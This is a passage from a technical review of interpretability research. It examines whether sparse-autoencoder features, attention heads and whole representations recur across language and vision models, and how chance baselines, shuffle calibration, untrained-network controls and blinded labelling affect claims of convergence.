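Changing the SAE's seed alone lowered the average from 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowered it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate latents, which may slightly favour it. For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matches also tended to be at the same relative depth.

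Labels could not have raised these scores, since Wang and colleagues matched every latent before they looked at what any of them responded to. The random SAEs also show that having hundreds of thousands of candidates doesn't explain the result. But the matching went in one direction, from each Pythia latent to its nearest neighbour in Mamba, so many Pythia latents could share one partner. A feature that stays in the residual stream from layer to layer may also appear in up to 12 of the Pythia SAEs and be counted each time.

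A bigger limitation is that the closest matches tend to be very simple latents. More than a quarter of Pythia latents had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95, and Wang and colleagues report that latents with correlations near 1 typically fire only on a particular token. Both models receive that token when they read the same text, so a latent for it may match even if training had little to do with it. The random SAEs do not control for this. Latents with more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples.

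Simple latents did not match best in every comparison. Between SAEs with different seeds on the same model, the simplest group matched less well on average than the next simplest. Unstable latents for word fragments, which Gerasimov and colleagues later found in GPT-2, may explain this, although the two studies matched latents differently.

Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, a task that induction heads perform in transformers. They gave the model the pattern A B … A and replaced parts of its internal state with values from a sequence with a different token in place of B. If the replaced part carries information about B, the model should become less likely to predict B.

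Replacing the running state in layer 17 just before the second A had the largest effect. Most of the information responsible for this effect had entered the state at the position after B. There, a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, had combined information about A and B. When A appears again, the model can use this combined information to retrieve B.

Mamba therefore uses a convolution and a running state for what a transformer does with two heads, and it stores the pair one position after B instead of at B. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one" and do not know why it occurs. The result is good evidence that the two architectures can share an algorithm while using different components, but it comes from one circuit in one small model, and they describe the comparison as qualitative. Because they started from a known algorithm, they could have missed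 other ways in which Mamba copies repeated text. However, their interventions could have failed to find the expected steps, and they also found a delay that was not part of the transformer description.

### Comparing groups of features by concept

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents that match across models are also arranged similarly within each model. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, the matching latents might be close together in another. The arrangements can be similar even if one model's coordinates are rotated relative to the other's.

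Lan and colleagues paired each latent with its most correlated latent in the other model. They removed pairs whose strongest tokens included punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents shared no keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs. They then compared the two sets of directions with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well a linear map can line up the main dimensions of the two sets. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other.

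The SVCCA similarity between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same latents were paired at random. The RSA similarity was 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairings. The latents are therefore arranged much more similarly in the two models than chance would produce, but the distances between them agree only weakly. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layers showed no significant similarity.

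Lan and colleagues also selected latents by concept, using lists of keywords such as "rage" for emotions. The table shows SVCCA scores for a pair of Pythia layers and a pair of Gemma layers, along with the average score after randomly shuffling the partners within each group.

| Concept | Pythia-70M and 160M | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
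| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the groups except countries in the Gemma models scored significantly higher than their shuffled versions. All the groups also scored higher than randomly chosen sets of latents of the same size. The shuffled scores were higher for small groups, such as the 24 Pythia latents for emotions, than for the 228 latents for time, so scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

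Choosing latents by label could raise the scores in this study, and Lan and colleagues say that removing the non-concept pairs raised them significantly. The keyword filter keeps pairs that share at least one strongly activating token. These pairs are the most likely to have a similar arrangement, though the filter doesn't guarantee one because it uses activations and the arrangement depends on decoder directions. The high scores therefore apply to a favourable minority of each dictionary.

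The shuffling control shows that the correct pairing matters within a group, and the random sets show that not every group of that size scores well. Neither control applies the keyword filter, since a random partner does not have to share a keyword. A stricter control would pair latents that share a strong token but are not each other's best match. If these pairs scored nearly as high, the similarity would come mostly from the words that the latents respond to.

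The correlations also came from small samples (30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma), so rare latents had few chances to fire. Lan and colleagues report that the results did not change drastically when they varied the text and the number of tokens.

### Latents from untrained transformers

To judge whether matched latents reflect anything the models have learned, we need to know what SAEs find in models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, every weight was random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model. Another kept the trained word embeddings, and a third used the model's weights from before training. A language model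 wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clear for Pythia-70M but narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is no consistent relation to the text, but a random network still has such a relation if it receives consistent word embeddings.

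Part of the explanation may be that language is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy networks that random layers may even strengthen this sparse structure. They leave open which explanation accounts for the result in transformers.

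The latents did differ in how many tokens they responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in randomised models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score does not show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs on trained models find none.

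This matters for universality because two untrained transformers could both have a latent accurately labelled "the word 'coffee'". A researcher who matched latents by label would correctly call it a shared feature, but the text and the tokeniser would be enough to explain the match.

Lan and colleagues tested whether their result could come from the text alone. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights but the original embeddings, and found very low SVCCA and RSA scores between them. This is evidence that the similar arrangements in trained models do not come from the text alone. But only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. When they trained SAEs on ordinary models with the same amount of data, 2% to 4% of pairs passed, compared with 20% to 30% for publicly available SAEs. The SAEs in the test may therefore have been too poor to reveal much similarity. The comparison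 also included only one untrained model. Comparing two untrained models would show how high the scores are when neither model has learned anything.

### Crosscoders and false differences

Some errors make models look less alike than they are. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so researchers don't have to match latents afterwards. Each latent has one strength, computed from both models' activations, and a separate direction for each model. If the direction for one model is close to zero in length, researchers treat the latent as specific to the other model. They often use this comparison to look for what changed when a company turned a base model into a chat assistant.

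According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the sparsity penalty can make shared latents look specific to one model. The standard penalty multiplies a latent's strength by the sum of its two direction lengths. Suppose a feature contributes an amount b to the base model's activations whenever it is present, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount c. Ignoring the other latents, training then minimises

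(b − c)² + λc

The minimum is at c = b − λ/2, or at zero if b is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a feature that contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model ends up with contributions of 0.8 and 0. The latent looks as if chat training created it, although the base model already had a weaker version.

The penalty can also allow a shared feature to split in two. The crosscoder could represent the feature with one latent that has a direction in each model, or with two latents that fire on the same inputs, one for each model. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent. BatchTopK discourages the split because it limits the number of active latents, and the split uses two instead of one. It also has no penalty on length, which removes the cause of the shrinkage.

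*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compares the two designs on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and were trained on a mix of web text and conversations. Each latent started with the same weights for both models, so any latent specific to one model became so during training.

Wang and colleagues warn that two models may represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which could lead a crosscoder to give them separate latents. They found no feature they could confidently call specific to Mamba or to Pythia, because a low correlation could mean either that the models have different features or that they share a complex one. Before concluding that a latent is specific to one model, a researcher should check whether the other model's activations also predict when it fires. A trained probe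 can show this if it performs better than a probe on an untrained model.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Searching a large SAE for latents related to a given property raises the multiple-testing problem again. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The method creates a fake copy of each latent. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the property in question. A classifier then receives both sets, and each latent gets the score

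W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its fake copy|

A latent with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, the method selects all latents with W of at least t, where t is the lowest threshold for which

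(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M carried information about the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. With q at 10%, the method selected 129 of them. Enkhbayar chose the 512 latents without using the sentiment labels, so the choice did not bias the test towards a positive result.

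Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry relevant information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The method does not support the second claim, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. If uninformative latents are evenly split between positive and negative scores, at least about 150 latents seem to carry some information, more than the 129 selected. The limit on false discoveries also depends on the fake copies being realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

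Even with perfect copies, the test would show only that a latent helps predict sentiment when the other latents are already known, and the model may not use that latent. Latents from an SAE trained on an untrained transformer might also pass, since words such as "terrible" are in the input. The experiment used one SAE, one model and one task, so it provides no evidence that the selected latents would recur. To test this, a researcher could run the selection separately on SAEs from two models, match all their latents without using the sentiment labels, and count how often both latents in a matched pair were selected. Repeating this with two untrained models would show how many such pairs can arise from the review text without the models having learned anything.

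## Do whole representations still converge once chance is subtracted?

SAE latents often don't match even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Some researchers therefore compare whole representations instead, meaning all the activations that a set of inputs produces in a layer. It then doesn't matter if one model's coordinates are rotated relative to the other's, or if one model splits a feature that the other keeps whole. The comparison needs no labels, and it even works between a vision model and a language model if each picture has a caption. However, you can't tell from a high score which features the two models share.

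### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation vector and then take the dot product of the vectors for every pair of inputs. If K(i, j) and L(i, j) are the two models' entries for inputs i and j, then

CKA = sum of K(i, j)·L(i, j) ÷ √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over every i and j. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. Suppose that a model with a single neuron gives a dog, a wolf and a car the activations −1, −1 and 2, and another gives them −2, 0 and 2. The three sums are 36, 36 and 64, so CKA is 36 ÷ √(36 × 64) = 0.75. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations makes no difference.

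Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the distances themselves and asks only which inputs are close together. For each input, researchers list the k most similar inputs in each model:

overlap = the average, over all inputs, of (number of neighbours on both lists) ÷ k

For example, two models might be compared on four photographs with k = 1. In one model, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. The other model is the same except that the lorry's nearest neighbour is the wolf. Three of the four neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.75. Random guessing would give 1/3 on average, since each photograph has three possible neighbours.

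### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis predicts this even for networks with different training objectives and data, or when one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

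Huh and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models, and took the highest neighbour overlap between any two layers, with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 study relied on neighbours because it found only a weak trend with CKA. When they repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the overlap was 0.135. That is far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but most neighbours still differed between the two models.

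### Subtracting chance

Larger models can score higher without being more alike, for two reasons that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out. One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. The top of the CKA formula equals a sum of squares, one for each pairing of a dimension in one model with a dimension in the other. Even if the models are unrelated, a finite sample makes each pair of dimensions look slightly correlated, and squares can't cancel out. Shi and colleagues give the exact average score when the inputs are paired at random:

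chance level of CKA = √(p × q) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and p and q are the layers' effective dimensions, which measure how many directions their activations spread over. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.10 for two layers with effective dimensions of 100 and about 0.39 for two with effective dimensions of 400. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k ÷ (n − 1), regardless of the layers' width.

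The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 24-layer models have 576. A researcher who reports the highest score across all pairs is therefore more likely to find a high one by chance when the models are deeper.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a procedure that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

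1. Compute the real score s, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and compute the score again in exactly the same way.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times. Put the real score and all the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold c.
4. Rescale the real score to (s − c) ÷ (1 − c), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

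The calibrated score is still 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.12, and a pair of large models scores 0.42 with a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are (0.20 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.09 and (0.42 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.11. The raw score rises by 0.22 but the calibrated score by only about 0.02, so calibration removes most of the apparent growth. The direction of such a small change depends on the formula, because only subtracting the threshold would give 0.08 and 0.07, a slight fall.

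Each shuffle has to repeat the search over layers because researchers report the highest score from that search, and the threshold must apply to that score. As in a search through many attention heads, a threshold suited to a single pair of layers is too low for the best of 144 pairs. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the search inflates the score less than it would if the pairs were independent, but the inflation still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues checked this with models made of pure noise that had between 2 and 128 layers. They found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured the deeper models, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

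### What survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to the Wikipedia pictures with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), and correlated each measure with the language models' rank in performance. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap with k = 10, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The two measures differed in the same way when language models were compared with video models.

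They conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" but not on a common global arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two models with the same global arrangement would also have the same neighbours. The evidence that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on still supports it, because the trend that faded was the one for CKA, a different measure.

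The similarity remained, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above the shuffled data on both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA rises as language models improve, but the correlation of 0.45 is still far from zero. The vision models in the CLIP family had also learned from captions, so their agreement with language models is less surprising. But the neighbour trend also appeared for models that had learned from pictures alone.

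One variant of CKA gives weight only to inputs that are very close together, so it tests whether models agree on short distances. Its raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration they were about zero, and most pairs of models were no more alike than shuffled ones. Gröger and colleagues infer that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

### Neighbours in a larger collection

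Whether ten neighbours count as "local" depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and the neighbours of a car may include other kinds of vehicle because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model can find captions that mention the same make of car. Both sets are sensible, but they no longer overlap.

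Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million pictures while still comparing the nearest neighbours of the same 1,024. The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. An overlap of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times the chance level, so it would be highly significant in a shuffle test. But most of the matches that survived at k = 1 were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers' filter had missed. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in the larger collections. Models that handle different kinds of data therefore seem to disagree about fine distinctions that models of the same kind agree on.

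When k grew with the collection, so that the neighbours were always the closest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. In a collection of a million pictures, the link with language-model performance disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours but returned for the nearest 10,000 (1%). Koepke and colleagues accept that the neighbour trend exists in the original test but deny that it is local. They think the neighbour overlap that remained after calibration and the CKA trend that faded both reflect the same broad categories.

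Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging a collection with k fixed changes the question, because the models now have to agree over shorter distances. They tested this on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. Each doubling cut the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, about 14% between two vision models, and 1% between two Pythia models with different seeds. If neighbours were random, each doubling would halve the overlap. Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger collection as a finer test, so the two groups differ less than their conclusions suggest. A larger set also doesn't lower the overlap much if the models agree closely, as the two Pythia models do.

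Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They ran the 1,024-picture test on 55 language models and measured performance with four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The overlap had levelled off, and a line fitted to the models from the 2024 study predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The old trend partly continued on two measures from the 2024 study that are closer to plain text prediction. Using the same vision model throughout may have limited how far the overlap could rise, although larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

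Short captions could also lower the scores, since a ten-word caption leaves out most of a picture. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, it reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. Measured by RSA, which here compares how the two models rank the distances between inputs, it reached only 51–58%.

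The researchers conclude that the models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three main dimensions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. Among photographs of the same class, such as one breed of dog, RSA was 77–85% of the level for vision models. Between classes, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to vision models, then, the models agree about as well within classes as between them.

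### Links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the Aristotelian claim. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them, so their results could differ for either reason. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into a single network. For n inputs it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

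They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. The overlap between trees rose with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure, as long as the measure ignores distances.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight:

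weight = exp(−|log(distance in model A ÷ distance in model B)| ÷ τ)

They first put the two models' distances on a common scale. The smaller τ is, the more a mismatch lowers the weight. If two inputs are 10% further apart in one model than in the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Some loss is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, so it is more informative that the trend with model capability also flattened. This agrees with the calibration result that neighbours converge and distances do not, but You and colleagues attribute the contrast to distance rather than scale.

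But the tree is a weaker test of global structure than it seems. Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links typically made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore largely measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly every pair. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size, as global convergence would require.

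### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because each group requires models to agree on something different. They arrange the requirements by strength:

| Two models must agree on | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|
| All distances | none of those above; the ideal form of the Platonic claim |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA |
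| Each input's k nearest neighbours | neighbour overlap |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | tree overlap |

Perfect agreement on any of the first four rows guarantees perfect agreement on the rows below it, except that neighbours and trees don't guarantee each other. For example, if one model's distances were the squares of another's, the two models would have the same distance order, neighbours and tree, but their CKA could be below 1. The Platonic claim therefore belongs at the top of the table, but its main evidence comes from near the bottom.

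The guarantee applies only to perfect agreement. Real models agree partly, so a pair can score well on a strict criterion and badly on a looser one. In the ImageNet test, the similarity between vision and language models came closer to the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA than by RSA, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most.

Shi and colleagues found that models order many distances differently. They tested whether the calibration result arises because models learn the same order of distances but stretch them differently, and found almost no support for this. Allowing any stretch that preserves the order explained about 0.1% or less of the typical mismatch in distances beyond what a straight-line fit did.

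### Which layers set the threshold

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that CKA stops rising. The threshold for the best-matching pair of layers tends to follow the highest chance level of any pair, which may be a different pair. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.42 and their own chance level is 0.15, but another pair has a chance level of 0.35. The threshold will be about 0.35, so calibration will remove most of the 0.42, even though chance explains much less of it. Calibration is therefore a fair test of whether the models have anything in common, but it doesn't measure well how much they share.

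They followed CKA through four families of language models. The table gives its rank correlation with model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They consider global convergence an open question. Like Gröger and colleagues, they found that calibration hardly changed the trend for neighbour overlap.

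Their explanation is incomplete. They expected calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum to preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each in this comparison, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also conflict for a version of CKA whose chance level is already corrected to zero, which calibration should barely affect. Its trend moved by 0.06 or less in the four families, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled the families and ranked models by performance instead of size, which may account for some of the difference.

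The neighbour trend has a weakness too, since it can depend on how activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing models, and later studies did the same. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and compared layers halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Calibration can't detect this dependence, because the shuffled data are prepared in the same way as the real data.

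### What a shuffle cannot rule out

Shuffling the captions breaks every connection between them and the pictures, so a score above the threshold shows only that the two representations correspond in some way. That correspondence could come from the data rather than from anything the models have learned.

Suppose the collection contains many snow scenes, which are mostly white and often have the word "snow" in their captions. Even with random weights, a vision network will tend to give similar activations to white pictures, and a language model will tend to give similar activations to captions that share words. The snow scenes would then be neighbours in both networks more often than after a shuffle, although neither network has learned what snow is. More shuffles or a stricter threshold wouldn't rule this out, because they would only make it more certain that the correspondence exists. SAEs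 trained on random transformers raise the same problem, since their latents can have accurate labels too.

An ordinary shuffle can also set the threshold too low when the data contain groups, such as several pictures from the same article, because pictures within a group aren't independent. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups. A related option is to exchange captions only between pictures of the same class. The threshold would then include whatever agreement the classes alone produce, and a score above it would be evidence that the representations also agree on finer distinctions.

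A stronger baseline would keep the correct pictures and captions but use untrained networks. Gröger and colleagues tried a limited version by passing the same random numbers through two unrelated networks with random weights. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They take this as evidence that calibration removes similarity that comes only from shared inputs. But random numbers have no equivalent of snow scenes, so the test provides little evidence about real photographs. The zero is also somewhat surprising, because a wide enough random linear map roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two such maps should agree more than shuffled data would.

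There is better evidence of convergence in vision models processing real photographs. Untrained networks shared some dimensions in Chen and Bonner's study, but they scored near the bottom of Mahner and colleagues' shuffle-corrected range, which suggests that training adds considerably to the convergence. Neither study compared pictures with captions, and the comparison with rotated neurons in the GPT-2 study tests only whether single neurons match.

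Simple properties of the inputs could provide another baseline. Gröger and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Cui and colleagues to estimate how much of a CKA or RSA score comes from similarity between the inputs, then remove it by regression. The main comparisons in the four 2026 papers don't use this correction or include untrained vision and language models on real captioned pictures. A simple input baseline would compare the pictures by colour and the captions by shared words, then compute the neighbour overlap between the two. If this overlap were close to 0.135, the original score would be poor evidence that the models had learned a shared representation of the world.

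## Study designs that separate the search from the test

Template searches and exhaustive comparisons have rarely measured the same thing. A study that ran both on the same models could show how much of the reported sharing comes from knowing what to look for. Suppose a team has described the induction head in one model and wants to know whether it exists in 25 others. The team randomly assigns labellers to two groups. One group receives the description and looks for heads that fit it. The other examines the same heads without knowing about the description and writes down what each head does.

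If both groups find induction heads in nearly every model, the networks share the part. If the first group finds far more, knowing the description caused the difference, and the size of that difference would measure an effect that has so far only been argued for. Heads in all 25 models may also continue repeated sequences but do so by different mechanisms, in which case whether the models share the part depends on how specifically it is described. No interpretability study appears to have made this comparison.

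### Six steps for one head type

Before looking at models B to Z, the team fixes the description, the threshold and the level at which models must agree. For induction heads, it could require that a head match prefixes, raise the probability of the token it attends to, and depend on a head in an earlier layer. These conditions concern function and connections, so heads in different positions can still match. To set the threshold, the team can run the search on one-layer transformers, which cannot form induction heads, and raise the threshold until matches there are rare. Setting the threshold this way limits chance matches, and fixing the description in advance stops anyone from broadening it later to include a head that almost qualifies. The team does need some pilot models, though, and their results cannot count in the final tally.

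In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing an SAE latent changes a vision model's output in the same way as removing its match from an SAE with another seed. Li developed the test on one layer, then fixed the tolerance, two controls and three comparisons before measuring three other settings. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed across settings, and none did when the second SAE had random directions. McCann, who also set numerical thresholds before his analysis, argues that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and that researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one.

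Next, labellers who don't know the earlier finding describe the candidate heads. They see where each head attends and what it adds to the output, but not the model's name or the head's score. This keeps them from using a familiar name to settle ambiguous cases. This step probably takes the most labour. At ten minutes a head, 20 heads from each of 25 models would take one person about 83 hours. Using language models would take less labour, but their training data includes descriptions of induction heads, and most interpretability researchers have read about them too. The team can reduce this problem by scoring each description on how well it predicts the head's attention on new text, so that a well-known name doesn't raise the score by itself.

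Some studies have used partial blinding. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the researchers guessed what nine randomly chosen latents meant from their connections alone, without seeing the text that activated them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two people rate descriptions of circuit components without knowing which language model had written them. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) used language models to label all 294,912 neurons in three models that differed only in seed. The records given to the labelling models did not identify the neuron, and the researchers froze the list of 24 classes before applying it. A second language model chose the same class for 76% of a sample and the same broad family for 92%. But the classes came from all three seeds, so the study did not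 test whether they would fit a new model. No study appears to have kept labellers unaware of a finding from another model.

The third step mixes decoys in with the candidates. Decoys are heads that failed the search or come from models that cannot have the component. Labellers who see only promising candidates may find a pattern in all of them. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), five graduate students checked GPT-4o's descriptions of 272 heads. The model was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases, and in 87% of its errors it reported a pattern that the students could not see in the data. Decoys measure how often labellers make this kind of error. If they give the induction description to 18 of 20 candidates but also to 6 of 20 decoys, their false-alarm rate is about 30%.

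Comparing rival labels helps catch descriptions that are too broad. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, while an induction head attends to the token after that copy. "Attends to repeated text" fits both, so the team should test which label better predicts each head's behaviour. Using decoys and rival labels mainly adds labelling time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a large test with decoys. At each layer sampled, a language model judged 1,000 latents that met a set of criteria and 1,000 that failed them, without being told which were which. Enkhbayar's fake copies of latents are a statistical version of the same idea.

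The fourth step is to test on text and models that were not used in the search. New text corrects for luck in picking the best-scoring head, and new models show whether the description applies beyond the models used to develop it. Testing on new text takes little computing time. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing each one hurt a copying task. Huang chose the top five on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind lowered it as much. The whole experiment took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor.

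Testing whether a pattern recurs in new models takes more than searching for the best match. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) began with two attention patterns typical of heads whose activity resembles human brain recordings, and used them as templates in 17 further models. It then grouped heads by their attention without using the templates. One pattern reappeared among the largest groups in all 17 models and the other in 13. A search for the best match to the second pattern would have returned a match in the other four models too.

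The team then intervenes on the heads that passed, to distinguish components that behave alike from those that only look alike. Ablation alone isn't enough to make this distinction. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, so they cannot be induction heads, because no earlier head can supply the information an induction head needs. Huang doesn't claim that they are induction heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) also reports heads that passed ablation and decoding tests. Their outputs could repair the model's answer on the same prompt, but their computation did not carry over cleanly to another prompt.

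A more specific test would use two prompts, one in which "Lovelace" follows "Ada" and one in which "Smith" does. The team takes the head's output at the second "Ada" in the first prompt and inserts it at the same place in the second prompt. If the head does what its name implies, "Lovelace" should become more likely. The test needs little computation for small models, but the code needs checking. Huang found that existing code for removing a head instead removed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. On the same task, the faulty and correct versions shared none of their top five heads.

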